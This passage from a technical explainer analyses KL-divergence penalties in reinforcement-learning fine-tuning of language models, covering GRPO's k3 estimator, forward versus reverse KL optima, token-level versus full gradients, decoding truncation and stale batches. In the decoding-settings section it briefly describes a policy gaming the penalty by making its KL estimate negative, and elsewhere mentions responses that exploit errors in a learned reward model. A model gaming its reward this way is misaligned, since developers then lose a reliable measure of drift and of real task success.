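### How the coefficients behave far from the reference

When δ is close to 1, −log δ and 1 − δ are almost equal, so k3 as a loss behaves much like the correct penalty. Tang and Munos suggest this as the reason the two gave similar results in a language model that stayed close to its reference. Farther away, the coefficients separate:

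| δ | What the policy has done | −log δ | 1 − δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Made the response 100 times as likely | 4.6 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | Doubled its probability | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Halved its probability | −0.69 | −1 |
| 100 | Made it 100 times less likely | −4.6 | −99 |

On responses that the policy has made more likely, 1 − δ never exceeds 1, so the penalty is almost the same whether a response is a thousand or a million times as probable as it was under the reference. The correct coefficient grows by 2.3 with each further tenfold increase. Liu and colleagues note that the policy often reaches this range late in training, when it has moved a lot of probability onto the responses that earn rewards.

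On responses that the policy has made less likely, the magnitude of 1 − δ grows roughly in proportion to δ and can produce very large updates. These samples are rare because δ averages 1 over the policy's samples, so at most one in a hundred can have a δ of 100 or more. But the variance of the coefficient is the chi-squared divergence that also makes k3 unreliable as a measurement.

In the earlier example, training cuts B's probability from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10,000. Averaged over all possible samples, the forward KL gradient pushes B's logit back up with a magnitude of 0.1, about 140 times that of the reverse KL. In principle, k3 as a loss is therefore much better at recovering a response that the policy has nearly dropped. But almost all of this push comes from samples of B, which have a coefficient of −999. Most batches contain no B and give almost no push, while a batch with one B gives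 a very large one.

### Where each penalty lets the policy settle

With a reward in the objective, the two divergences lead to different policies even if training works perfectly. Under the reverse KL, the ideal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. Under the forward KL, Tang and Munos give the ideal policy as

π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (c − r(y)),

where the constant c, which is larger than any reward, makes the probabilities sum to one.

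Suppose one response earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0, and the reference produces the rewarded response with probability q. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the probability of the rewarded response under each ideal policy:

reverse KL: qe^(1/β) / (1 − q + qe^(1/β))

forward KL: ½ [1 − β + √((1 − β)² + 4βq)].

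If q is one in a million and β is 0.1, the rewarded response reaches a probability of about 2% with the reverse KL penalty and about 90% with the forward KL penalty. The policy drifts 0.19 nats from the reference with the reverse penalty and 12.1 nats with the forward one.

The coefficients explain the gap. At the optimum, the reward minus β times the penalty's coefficient must be the same for every response, since otherwise the policy could gain by moving probability from one to another. With the forward KL, the coefficient on the rewarded response can't exceed 1, so the penalty can take away at most 0.1 of its reward, leaving 0.9. Once the total probability of the other responses has fallen to 10%, δ is 10 for each of them, the coefficient is −9, and the penalty adds 0.9 to their reward of zero, matching the rewarded response. The result hardly depends on q, so even a response with a reference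 probability of one in a billion would reach 90%.

With the reverse KL, raising the rewarded response's probability from one in a million to 90% would give it a coefficient of 13.7 and a penalty of 1.37, which exceeds the reward. The reward and penalty balance at a probability of 2%, or about 0.002% if the response's reference probability is one in a billion.

The reverse KL can be less strict than the forward KL. If β is 0.05 instead of 0.1, the one-in-a-million response reaches 99.8% under the reverse KL and 95% under the forward KL. The forward KL also protects unrewarded responses better. If the reference produces two responses equally often and only one earns a reward of 1, then with β = 0.1 the other falls to 4.8% under the forward KL and 0.005% under the reverse KL.

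Tang and Munos saw the difference in simulated training with a hundred possible responses and random rewards. They trained with k3 as a loss. As they increased the number of samples per update, the final policy kept getting closer to the forward-KL optimum, but its distance from the reverse-KL optimum stopped shrinking.

These are the optima of a one-step problem, and training can approach them only if the policy samples the rewarded response. If that response has a probability of one in a million, a program that samples 64 responses at a time to the same question would need about 16,000 groups on average to sample it once. Until then, neither the reward nor the penalty directly raises the response's probability, even with the forward KL, which permits a jump to 90%.

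### Repairing the gradient

The simplest fix is to use k2 in the loss instead of k3. Liu and colleagues recommend this, along with k1 in the reward, and note that ProRL, a method for long training runs, already uses k2 in the loss. The value of k2 is still a biased estimate of the KL divergence, so developers need a separate estimate to monitor drift.

A version in verl, another open-source library, combines k3's value with k2's gradient. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* gives the formula as

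k2 − sg(k2) + sg(k3),

where sg, for "stop gradient", tells the software to treat what is inside the brackets as a constant. The two k2 terms cancel in value, leaving k3. Only the first has a derivative, so the gradient is that of k2.

Another option is to put the same estimate in both places, which restores both parts of the product rule. *A Comedy of Estimators* notes that this recovers the correct gradient for samples from the current policy. With k3, it does so on every sample, because

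(δ − 1 − log δ) + (1 − δ) = −log δ.

With k1, the combined coefficient is k1 + 1, which is correct on average but noisier when the policy is near the reference and k1 is small. The method does not work with k2, because restoring both parts gives the gradient of k2's average, which is not the divergence. In the example, the result is 0.172 instead of 0.222.

Zhang and Ba do the same within the loss. They multiply k3 by π(y)/sg(π(y)), a ratio that always equals 1 but whose derivative is the score function, so the product rule adds the missing part of the gradient. They also give a simpler estimate, sg(k1) multiplied by the same ratio. Both estimates are correct on average in value and gradient.

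*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons on reinforcement learning for language models, says that nearly every implementation of GRPO gets the penalty wrong. It advises developers to put the KL term in the reward until libraries correct the k3 loss. But this can cause another problem, because GRPO then divides the penalty by the group's standard deviation.

Suppose the responses in a group are all wrong or all right, so that their task rewards are equal. Without a penalty, the group provides no training signal. With k1 in the reward, the only differences within the group come from the penalty. Both their size and their standard deviation are proportional to β, so β cancels when the differences are divided by the standard deviation. Even a tiny penalty then produces a full-strength training signal.

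Leaving the penalty in the loss avoids this but makes its relative weight depend on how hard the question is. GRPO divides the reward by its standard deviation, which is √(p(1 − p)) for a 0-or-1 reward when the model answers correctly with probability p. This doubles the reward's gradient when p is 0.5 and multiplies it by about ten when p is 0.01, but leaves the penalty's gradient unchanged. The penalty's relative weight is therefore about five times smaller on the harder question. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* shows that, for such rewards, the division makes GRPO maximise 2 arcsin √p instead of p.

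That paper's solution is to normalise the rewards before subtracting the k1 penalty. In its experiments, subtracting the penalty before normalising made training collapse for all three models. *A Comedy of Estimators* found that training was stable with k1 in the reward. Its update formula subtracts a baseline but doesn't divide by a standard deviation, which may account for the difference. The advice to put k1 in the reward is therefore safe for algorithms that only subtract a baseline, but not for standard GRPO.

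### Is k3 as a loss a bug or a design?

Tang and Munos call it a bug. Liu and colleagues agree, and trace it to the assumption that a good estimate of a quantity must also make a good loss. They point out that *DeepSeekMath* justified k3 as an unbiased estimator. k3 is an unbiased estimator of the reverse KL, so GRPO's developers probably didn't intend to penalise the forward KL.

A penalty can be useful even if its effect was unintended. Zhang and colleagues treat the direction of the KL as one of several design choices and derive a matching loss for each direction. Their objection to GRPO's penalty is that it lacks a correction for samples from an older policy. When the correction is included and the gradient also flows through it, k3 gives the gradient of the reverse KL.

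The argument for the forward KL is that it stops a policy from abandoning what the reference could do. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* tested this by training three Qwen3 models on mathematics and then on general chat. It scored their remaining mathematical ability on a scale where 100 is the level before chat training and 0 is the level after chat training without a penalty:

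| Model size | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 68 | 71 |
| 1.7 billion | 26 | 73 |
| 4 billion | −340 | 45 |

The negative score means that the largest model forgot more with the reverse KL than with no penalty. The theory of the reverse KL does not predict this, so a problem with the implementation or the settings may have contributed. The advantage on the smallest model was slight.

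The forward KL also did better in Zhang and Ba's search-engine experiment, with an average accuracy of 42.3% against 36.4% for the reverse KL. But adding a term that encourages varied output raised the reverse-KL result to 42.5%, so the benefit seems to come from the variety that the forward KL preserves. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* instead reports that the reverse KL worked better in mathematics, and suggests that the forward KL kept the output more varied than was useful.

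Even the favourable results are weak evidence for k3 as a loss, because they come from better ways of estimating the forward KL. When Zhang and Ba used k3 on sampled tokens instead of summing over the reference's top 32 tokens, with the same kind of moving reference, accuracy was 34.8%. Both methods target the same divergence at each token, but k3 can restore a neglected token's probability only when the policy samples that token. Developers who want the forward KL can avoid this weakness by summing over the reference's most likely tokens or by training on responses sampled from the reference.

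The choice also depends on what the penalty is for. If the reward comes from a reliable checker, a response that has a one-in-a-million probability and scores 1 is a correct solution the model rarely found, and letting its probability reach 90% is an improvement. If the reward comes from a learned model, the same response may be a string that exploits an error in that model, and a coefficient that stops growing at 1 is a serious weakness.

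## From single tokens to whole responses

The previous section treated a response as one choice, but a language model generates a response as a sequence of hundreds or thousands of tokens. Training code usually computes a penalty for each token, differentiates it, and adds up the results. Even if every token-level gradient is correct, the sum is generally not the gradient of the whole response's divergence, because early tokens change the context for later ones, and the fine-tuned model and the reference may differ far more in some contexts than in others.

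### The immediate and future parts

Let ℓₜ be the log ratio of policy to reference at token t, which is k1 for that token, and let gₜ be the token's score function. Both add up over a response. For a response of n tokens, the single-choice formula for the gradient becomes

∇KL(π‖π_ref) = E[(ℓ₁ + … + ℓₙ)(g₁ + … + gₙ)].

Multiplying this out gives n² products. When a log ratio is paired with the score function of a later token, the product averages to zero: the log ratio already has its value when the policy draws the later token, and the score function averages to zero over the possible draws. Tang and Munos drop these products and split the rest in two:

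immediate part: E[Σₜ ℓₜ gₜ]

future part: E[Σₜ (ℓₜ₊₁ + … + ℓₙ) gₜ].

The immediate part is the sum of the correct token-level gradients. The future part comes from each token's influence on later openings. Together they give the cumulative form, which credits each token with the log ratios from its own position to the end:

∇KL(π‖π_ref) = E[Σₜ (ℓₜ + ℓₜ₊₁ + … + ℓₙ) gₜ].

Suppose the policy and the reference each start with A half the time and B half the time. After A, the policy always writes one particular token, to which the reference gives a probability of 37%, so the log ratio for that token is 1 nat. After B, the models agree. The log ratio of the first token is zero, so the token-level gradient on the first choice is 0. The full gradient uses cumulative coefficients, which are 1 for A and 0 for B. Its value on A's logit is 0.5 × 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.25, which discourages the policy from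 starting with A.

Token-level gradients can cause more drift than a reward requires. Suppose that after A only the policy's token earns a reward of 1, while after B every token does. With a small β, a policy trained on token-level gradients still opens with A half the time, because both openings lead to the same reward and neither has any divergence of its own. This policy drifts by 0.5 nats. A policy trained on the full gradient opens with A 27% of the time and earns the same reward with a drift of 0.38 nats.

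### Which penalties include the future part

For a single token, k2 as a loss and k1 in the reward have identical gradients. For a whole response, k2 gives only the immediate part of the gradient if the code sums half the squared log ratio of each token, and the full gradient if it takes half the square of the response's total log ratio. k1 in the reward, as *A Comedy of Estimators* describes it, also gives the full gradient, because every token receives the whole response's total. That total includes the log ratios of earlier tokens, which add noise but no bias.

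Exact sums over the vocabulary remove noise from the immediate part, but they don't help here because they compare the models only at prefixes the policy has already sampled.

Using token-level k3 as a loss has a further problem. At each position, its average gradient is that of the forward KL, but the openings are sampled from the policy, whereas the forward KL between whole responses uses openings sampled from the reference. With openings from the reference, the token-level gradients would add up to the full gradient of that KL, because the policy's parameters don't affect what the reference generates. Tang and Munos conclude that token-level k3 does not produce even part of the gradient of either the forward or the reverse KL between whole responses.

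### A test without a reward

To see how much this matters in a real model, Tang and Munos used on-policy distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one on text the small model generates. The reference was a Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters, and the policy was one with 8 billion. They trained the policy only to reduce the divergence, with no reward, using 7,500 mathematics questions and four samples per gradient.

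Token-level k3 barely reduced the divergence. The correct token-level gradient reduced it steadily, and the full gradient reduced it faster. Cutting noise improved the full gradient further, either by using the cumulative form or by keeping the response's total log ratio and subtracting the average total of the other samples.

This is strong evidence about which gradient closes a large gap between the model and its reference when no reward opposes it. Ordinary fine-tuning, however, starts with no gap, and the reward then opens one. Tang and Munos found little difference between k3 as a loss and the correct token-level gradient while the gap stayed small.

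### The noise in the full gradient

The future part adds many random terms to each token's coefficient. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a choice between a token-level update that is biased for the response's divergence and a full update with high variance. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (2026) derives worst-case variance bounds that grow with the square of the response length for the token-level gradient and with its fourth power for the full gradient. In a small two-task experiment in the same paper, giving future terms more weight made the gradient noisier and training less stable.

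Typical noise is less extreme than the bounds. If the log ratios in a thousand-token response have a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.14, and are independent of each other and of the score functions, the variance of the cumulative gradient is about 2,000 times that of the token-level gradient. Most of the excess comes from the expected total, which is the same whichever token the policy picks and so carries no information. Subtracting it reduces the factor to about 500. Tang and Munos note that a good baseline for each position is hard to compute, which limits how much the cumulative form can be improved.

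Zhang and Ba argue that for long reasoning with reliable rewards, the token-level penalty is the better choice even though it isn't the gradient of the stated objective. In their search-engine experiment, GRPO reached an average accuracy of 31.2%, and 34.8% when they replaced the fixed reference with a moving average of the policy. WARP, an earlier method with a moving reference and a response-level penalty, reached 10.6%. But WARP as originally published also merges the weights of separately trained models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty. Zhang and Ba also compare accuracy, not drift, so a penalty could do well in their test by restraining the policy less.

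Response length may explain part of the disagreement. Every additional token on which the models differ adds to the response's divergence, so the full gradient pushes the model to end its response early. The token-level gradient doesn't have this effect, because the penalty on the decision to stop includes only that decision's own log ratio. With a divergence of 0.01 nats per token and β = 0.04, another thousand tokens of reasoning would have to raise the expected reward by 0.4 to offset the added penalty.

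### Adding the future part to GRPO

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* puts the cumulative form into GRPO with a method called FRPO. The program first computes each response's advantage, meaning its normalised reward. It then subtracts from the advantage at each token

β · (ℓₜ + ℓₜ₊₁ + … + ℓₙ).

This takes about ten lines of code and no extra passes through either model. The paper tested it on three Qwen3 base models trained on about 12,000 mathematics problems. The table averages the scores over six benchmarks, counting a problem as solved if at least one of 16 attempts is right:

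| Model size | No penalty | Token-level penalty in the loss | FRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 49.5% | 50.9% | 52.2% |
| 4 billion | 59.1% | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| 30 billion | 64.6% | 61.8% | 72.6% |

FRPO's advantage is large only on the largest model. On the 4-billion-parameter model the token-level penalty did better, mainly because of its results on two sets of 30 competition problems. Average accuracy per attempt follows the same pattern, with FRPO leading the token-level penalty by 8 points on the largest model, trailing it by 2 on the middle one and tying it on the smallest.

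The comparison also changes both the direction of the penalty and its strength. With β = 0.01 and 0.01 nats per token, the first token of a thousand-token response receives a penalty of 0.1 under FRPO and 0.0001 under a token-level penalty with the same β. A stronger token-level penalty might have recovered some of the gain. The paper reports that FRPO also kept the policy closer to the reference, as measured by PPO-KL. In verl, the library used in the experiments, the metric with that name normally compares the policy with the version that generated the batch, so the result may reflect smaller update steps rather than less drift from the reference.

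The expected pressure towards short answers did not appear either. In the paper's worked cases, FRPO produced longer reasoning than the token-level penalty did, possibly because the reward for correct answers outweighed the disadvantage of length.

FRPO uses k1 for the log ratios. If k3 replaces it, the future part is still correct on average, since k3 is an unbiased estimate of each later token's divergence, but the token's own term becomes the k3-in-reward coefficient, which pushes the policy the wrong way. The paper favors k1, but on the smallest model the final scores hardly differ, at 52.2% for k1 and 52.4% for k3. Subtracting a rough baseline based on the average divergence per token and the number of tokens left lowered the k3 version's score to 47.9%.

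*FIPO* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar name, "Future-KL", for a different quantity, the sum of log ratios between the current policy and the slightly older one that generated the samples. The method uses this sum to scale each token's advantage up by as much as 20%. It doesn't pull the policy towards a fixed reference. With this scaling, a 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 50% to 56%, which supports assigning credit more finely to individual tokens but not adding a KL penalty. Training was unstable until the developers excluded tokens with extreme ratios from the sums, and any method that adds up log ratios over long responses could have the same problem.

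### Sums and means

The same β can give a much stronger penalty when it multiplies the sum of the per-token log ratios than when it multiplies their mean. A thousand-token response averaging 0.01 nats per token has a total log ratio of about 10 nats. With β = 0.04, the penalty on the sum is 0.4, a large deduction from a reward of 1. The penalty on the mean is only 0.0004, and β would have to be 40 to have the same effect.

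Using the mean in the reward also lets the policy halve its penalty by adding another thousand tokens on which the two models agree, although the total divergence stays at 10 nats.

In GRPO's original loss, the average over tokens covers both the reward term and the penalty, so dividing by the length doesn't change their balance within a response. The penalty is weak there because it contains only the immediate part. With log ratios of around 0.14 in size, a β of 0.04 contributes about 0.006 to a token's coefficient, while the advantage is typically around 1. *A Comedy of Estimators* writes the GRPO objective differently, with the response's whole divergence outside the average over tokens. Read literally, this version gives the penalty on a thousand-token response a thousand times as much weight relative to the reward. A reported β is therefore hard to interpret without the formula it is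 used in.

*FIPO* averages over all tokens in a group instead of within each response first. In a group with one response of 100 tokens and one of 1,000, averaging within responses first gives each token in the short response ten times the weight of a token in the long one. The penalty per token is therefore weakest in long responses, where the most drift can build up. Averaging over the group gives all 1,100 tokens equal weight.

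### Discounting

Reinforcement learning programs often multiply a reward that arrives k steps later by γᵏ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If each token's reward includes the penalty, γ = 1 gives the cumulative form and γ = 0 gives the token-level form. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* uses intermediate values of γ to trade bias against variance.

That works in distillation because the log ratios are the whole training signal. In ordinary fine-tuning, the same discount also applies to the reward for the final answer. The table shows what the first token of a thousand-token response is credited with at 0.01 nats per token:

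| γ | Divergence charged to the first token | Share of the final reward it receives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 nats | 100% |
| 0.999 | 6.3 nats | 37% |
| 0.99 | 1.0 nat | 0.004% |
| 0 | 0.01 nats | 0% |

At the first token, discounting with γ = 0.99 reduces the penalty to a tenth of its full size and the reward to almost nothing, so the penalty is about 2,300 times as large relative to the reward as it would be without discounting. Near the end of the response, discounting hardly changes this ratio. A developer who wants a shorter horizon for the penalty would do better to discount only the log ratios.

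PPO can also limit noise with its second network, which learns to predict the remaining reward, including penalties. These predictions can replace much of the future sum, but the future part is then only as accurate as the predictions.

### Dividing by the group's spread

When the penalty sits in the reward, GRPO divides it by the group's standard deviation along with everything else. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* shows that in large groups the average gradient for one question is

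∇[p − β · KL(π‖π_ref)] / σ,

where p is the probability of a correct answer and σ the standard deviation of the combined reward. The paper calls this a distortion, because it takes GRPO's objective to be 2 arcsin √p minus an undivided penalty. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, credit the proof of the arcsine form to Davis and Recht. Measured against the ordinary objective J, the division does less harm. For a single question it changes the length of the step but not its direction, so reward and penalty still balance at the same policy. It does change how much each question counts in an update that affects them all.

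The penalty also contributes to σ. If D is the response's total log ratio and r its task reward,

σ² = p(1 − p) − 2β · Cov(r, D) + β² · Var(D).

Suppose the policy answers correctly 1% of the time, β is 0.04, and D has a standard deviation of 4.5 nats and is unrelated to correctness. Dividing by σ then multiplies the reward's gradient by ten without the penalty and by about five with it. On a question the policy gets right half the time, the penalty barely changes σ.

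Differences in length can even reverse the ranking within a group. With β = 0.04 and 0.01 nats per token, a correct response of 3,000 tokens scores 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, while a wrong one of 100 tokens scores −0.04. The objective J contains the same tradeoff, so the remedy is a smaller β. Someone who moves a penalty from the loss to the reward without changing β could easily cause this reversal, which may have contributed to the collapses that *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* reports for k1 in the reward.

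When the penalty is in the loss, the division strengthens only the reward. *Plan-R1* (2025), a paper on planning routes for self-driving cars, points out that the penalty may therefore suppress learning if a developer removes the division without lowering β. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that, in groups with a single correct answer, removing the division shrinks the reward's contribution by a factor of nearly 3 for groups of 8 and up to 10 for groups of 64 to 128.

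Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, skips dividing by the standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) argues that how a method handles the standard deviation, not its baseline, determines what it optimises. DAPO, another variant, discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. It has no KL penalty, but if a developer adds one to the loss, the discarded groups don't help keep the model near the reference. Standard GRPO keeps these groups, and the model learns from them only through the KL penalty.

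Dividing rewards by their standard deviation also changes how far the ideal policy moves. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) computes the forward KL between the starting model and the ideal policy when β is large. With raw 0-or-1 rewards, it is about p(1 − p)/(2β²), where p is the starting model's accuracy on the question. With the divided rewards, it is about 1/(2β²) for any p, which is about a hundred times larger than with raw rewards on a question the model gets right 1% of the time.

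That calculation fixes the standard deviation at its starting value, whereas GRPO recomputes it as the policy improves. With the arcsine objective, an undivided penalty and β = 1, a policy that starts at 1% accuracy settles at about 15%, compared with 2.7% under J. A policy that starts at 50% would reach 73% under J. Under the arcsine objective, the reward pushes accuracy up more strongly than the penalty pulls it down at every level of accuracy, so the optimal policy is always right. Finite groups weaken this effect. At 99% accuracy, 92% of groups of eight contain only correct answers, and the reward contributes nothing to the update from those groups.

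## Samples that do not come from the model being trained

Every estimate and gradient so far has been an average over responses from the current policy. Training code often has other samples. The generation software may skip unlikely tokens, the batch may be several updates old, or the program that writes the text may compute slightly different probabilities from the program that trains on it. Let s be the distribution that the text actually came from. Adding and subtracting log s(y) inside the average of k1 gives

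E_s[log π(y) − log π_ref(y)] = KL(s‖π_ref) − KL(s‖π).

When s is the policy, the second term is zero and k1 averages to the drift. Otherwise k1 averages to a different quantity, and taking more samples doesn't correct the error. Individual k1 values can be negative from ordinary noise even when s is the policy, but the average itself is negative whenever s is closer to the reference than to the policy.

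### Decoding settings

Generation software can alter the model's probabilities before drawing a token. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and nucleus (top-p) sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability reaches p. A temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the more likely tokens, and one above 1 spreads it more evenly. If the training code then computes the log ratios from the unaltered probabilities, the samples come from a different distribution than the one used in the log ratios.

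Suppose the reference gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the policy gives them 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. The true divergence is 0.0205 nats.

| How the software samples | Average of k1 |
|---|---|
| From the full distribution | +0.0205 |
| Temperature 2 | +0.036 |
| Temperature 0.5 | −0.008 |
| Top two tokens only | −0.047 |
| Top token only | −0.223 |

In the last row every sample is the first token, so k1 is log(0.4/0.5) = −0.223 every time, and there is no noise from which a reader could detect the problem. The average is negative because this policy is flatter than its reference. When the policy is sharper than its reference, truncation makes the estimate too high. In the earlier two-response example, where the policy writes A 80% of the time and the reference 50%, sampling only the top response gives 0.470 instead of the true KL of 0.193. Training for reward usually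 sharpens a policy, so truncation will often make drift look too large.

The *Training FAQ* in Hugging Face's TRL documentation warns that when the penalty is in the reward, a policy can earn extra reward by making the estimate negative, which can be much easier than learning the task. The concern in *MDPO* about rewarding "negative divergences" therefore applies here, although it was misplaced for fresh samples.

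With k1 in the reward, the coefficient of −0.223 makes the sampled token more likely, which moves it back towards the reference, so the policy doesn't gain by lowering that token's probability. It gains through earlier tokens, which receive credit for the log ratios that follow them. Suppose an earlier token can lead either to an opening where the two models agree or to the three-token choice above, with only the top token sampled. The second opening adds drift, yet its penalty is 0.223β lower. A hundred such tokens would contribute −22 nats to the penalty, which adds 0.9 to the reward at β = 0.04, almost as much as the reward for a correct answer.

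Using k1 as a loss directly changes the sampled token's probability. The token's score function no longer averages to zero, because the policy's other tokens are never sampled. Training therefore keeps lowering the probability of whichever token is most likely, which flattens the distribution.

A forced minimum length has a similar effect, because the software forbids the end-of-response token until the response reaches that length. A version of the FAQ quoted in a forum thread, *Negative KL-divergence RLHF implementation*, describes a policy that gives the end-of-response token a very high probability and all other tokens very low ones. (The current FAQ has these the other way round, which would make k1 positive.) If the policy gives ending a probability of 0.9, the reference gives it 0.1, and the two agree on the relative probabilities of the other tokens, every forced token has a k1 of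 log(0.1/0.9), or −2.2. The policy can then gain by giving a high probability to ending early, because each token it is forced to add lowers the penalty.

Padding, also discussed in the same thread, is the filler tokens that bring shorter responses in a batch up to the length of the longest. The policy didn't sample these tokens, so the code must exclude them from the KL estimate. Twenty padding tokens that are each a thousand times less likely under the policy than under the reference would add −138 nats to the estimate. Hugging Face recommends sampling with no minimum length and no top-k or top-p truncation.

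Switching to k3 makes the error harder to notice. According to PyTorch's *k3_kl_token_estimate* documentation page, the average of k3 on tokens from another source is still nonnegative but no longer estimates either KL divergence. In the top-token example, this average is 0.027, which is close to the true value only by coincidence. If the policy's probabilities in that example were 0.5, 0.05 and 0.45, the drift would be 0.275 nats, but k1, k2 and k3 would all be zero on every sample.

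Some developers want truncation anyway. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) explains that top-p sampling keeps extremely unlikely tokens out of the training data. DeepSeek's code records which tokens were available at each step and applies the same restriction to the policy during training. If only the top token is available, the restricted policy gives it probability 1, so k1 is log(1/0.5) = 0.693, which is the correct divergence of the generated text from the reference. k3 would still be only 0.193, as in the earlier example of two uniform distributions.

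An exact sum over the vocabulary avoids the problem at each token. It uses the policy's own probabilities as weights, so it gives 0.0205 whichever token the software picked.

### Stale batches

Generating text is slow, so trainers often split a large batch of samples into several parts and update the model after each. In asynchronous training, an older copy of the model keeps generating text while the trainer updates the current one. In both cases, the samples come from an old policy, π_old.

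In the two-response example, suppose a batch is sampled when the policy writes A 80% of the time, and updates on that batch raise this to 90%. The drift rises from 0.193 to 0.368 nats, but the average of k1 on the batch falls from 0.193 to 0.148. If A reached 97%, the drift would be 0.56 and the average of k1 would be −0.03. As the policy moves away from both the reference and the old policy, the second term of the identity grows and cancels the first.

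The standard correction is an importance weight, w = π(y)/π_old(y). Multiplying by it turns an average over the old policy's samples into one over the current policy's, because π_old(y) · w = π(y). Zhang and colleagues point out that GRPO's k3 term lacks this weight. With the weight included and differentiated, the product rule gives

∇(w · k3) = w · k3 · ∇log π(y) + w · (1 − δ) · ∇log π(y) = −w · log δ · ∇log π(y),

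and the average over the old policy's samples is exactly the gradient of the reverse KL. The omission matters even on the first update. Although w then equals 1 for every sample, its derivative makes the same repair as the ratio by which Zhang and Ba multiply k3.

On later updates, the samples also have the wrong proportions. The table gives the average gradient on A's logit when the policy writes A 90% of the time and the batch comes from the 80% policy:

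| Penalty | Importance weight | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Exact reverse KL | – | 0.198 |
| k3 as a loss | Yes | 0.198 |
| k1 in the reward, log ratio fixed at sampling | Yes | 0.125 |
| k2 as a loss | No | 0.337 |
| k3 as a loss | No | 0.756 |
| k1 as a loss | No | −0.100 |

Without the weight, k2 and k3 pull too hard on B, which makes up 20% of the batch but only 10% of the policy's current output. They would pull too weakly on a response that the updates had made more common. k1 as a loss has no average effect on fresh samples, but on these samples it makes A even more likely. It lowers the average of k1 by increasing the policy's divergence from the sampler, and the reference has no effect on the update.

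PPO's usual penalty has a milder fault. Zang notes that the log ratio in PPO's reward compares the reference with the old policy, not the current one. PPO's objective supplies the weight, but the penalty still omits any drift added by updates on the current batch. Liu and colleagues advise recomputing the coefficient on each pass through the batch. When the penalty goes in the loss, Zang proposes computing it over the whole vocabulary, which removes the need for a weight on the next token.

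DeepSeek has since added the missing weight to GRPO. *DeepSeek-V3.2* multiplies k3 at each token by the current policy's probability divided by the old policy's. According to the paper, the original gradient gives huge weights to tokens that are much less likely under the policy than under the reference, and the resulting noisy updates degrade later samples and destabilise training. In the earlier example of a probability cut from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10,000, the original coefficient was −999. If the batch was sampled when the probability was 1 in 1,000, the corrected coefficient is 0.1 × (−6.9), or −0.69. The paper reports that a weak penalty or none works better for mathematics. It doesn't report a training run that isolates the added weight.

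The weight can become large if updates have made a token much more likely since it was sampled. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest clipping the penalty as well as weighting it, as PPO does for the reward. They first replace the penalty loss with its gradient coefficient, treated as a constant. This coefficient can be merged with the reward under a single clip or kept as a separate term with its own clip. Merging is simpler, but when clipping removes a sample's gradient, it removes the penalty's part too. Separate terms let a developer allow larger upward steps for the reward while keeping a narrow clipping range for the penalty. They also prevent reward normalisation from changing β.

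The two-part formula has a sign problem as printed. PPO takes the smaller of the clipped and unclipped terms, which is the cautious choice for a quantity being maximised. Liu and colleagues use the same rule for the KL term but then subtract the result. Suppose the policy already favours a response more than the reference does, and the response has become 50% more likely since sampling. With a clipping band of 0.8 to 1.2, the smaller term is the clipped one, which has no gradient. The penalty therefore stops pulling the policy back towards the reference just when the policy has moved away from it. Taking the larger term for the penalty, or applying the minus sign before the comparison, would fix this.

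### Weights for tokens and weights for responses

DeepSeek's weight applies to one token at a time. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that such a ratio corrects how often a token follows a given opening, but not how often that opening occurs.

The earlier example with two openings shows the error. After A the policy and reference differ by 1 nat, and after B they agree. Suppose the old policy opened with A half the time, like the reference, and updates have cut this to 27%. The current drift is 0.11 nats from the first token plus 0.27 from the second, or 0.38 in total. Token-level weights get the first part right, but they still average the second over a batch in which half the responses open with A, so they estimate it as 0.5 and the total as 0.61. The gradient has the same bias, in addition to any error caused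 by the loss omitting the future part.

A response-level weight, the product of all the token weights, removes this bias. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) shows how the two are related. If each token's weight is 1 + eₜ, then

(1 + e₁)(1 + e₂)…(1 + eₙ) ≈ 1 + e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ,

and the gradient with token-level weights corresponds to the right-hand side. The approximation is good only while the two policies are close over the whole response. For a thousand tokens that each have a weight of 1.001, the product is 2.7 and the sum gives 2. With weights of 1.01, the product is about 21,000 and the sum gives 11. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) draws the consequence that an update can improve the token-level objective and still lower the real one.

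The same multiplication makes response-level weights noisy. If the token weights are independent and each has variance v, the average squared weight for a response of n tokens is (1 + v)ⁿ. The variance therefore grows exponentially with length, as *VESPO* (2026) also notes. With v = 0.01 and a thousand tokens, the average squared weight is about 21,000, so it would take roughly 21,000 stale responses to provide as much information as one fresh response.

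Developers limit the effect of large weights by capping them or discarding the responses that have them, but both methods bring back some bias. Li and Liu (2025) argue in *When Speed Kills Stability* that the bias of token-level weights is tolerable when it comes only from policy updates, which clipping can control, but not when the generation software adds a large mismatch. According to *A Comedy of Estimators*, current code uses token-level weights when the penalty is in the reward and none when it is in the loss.

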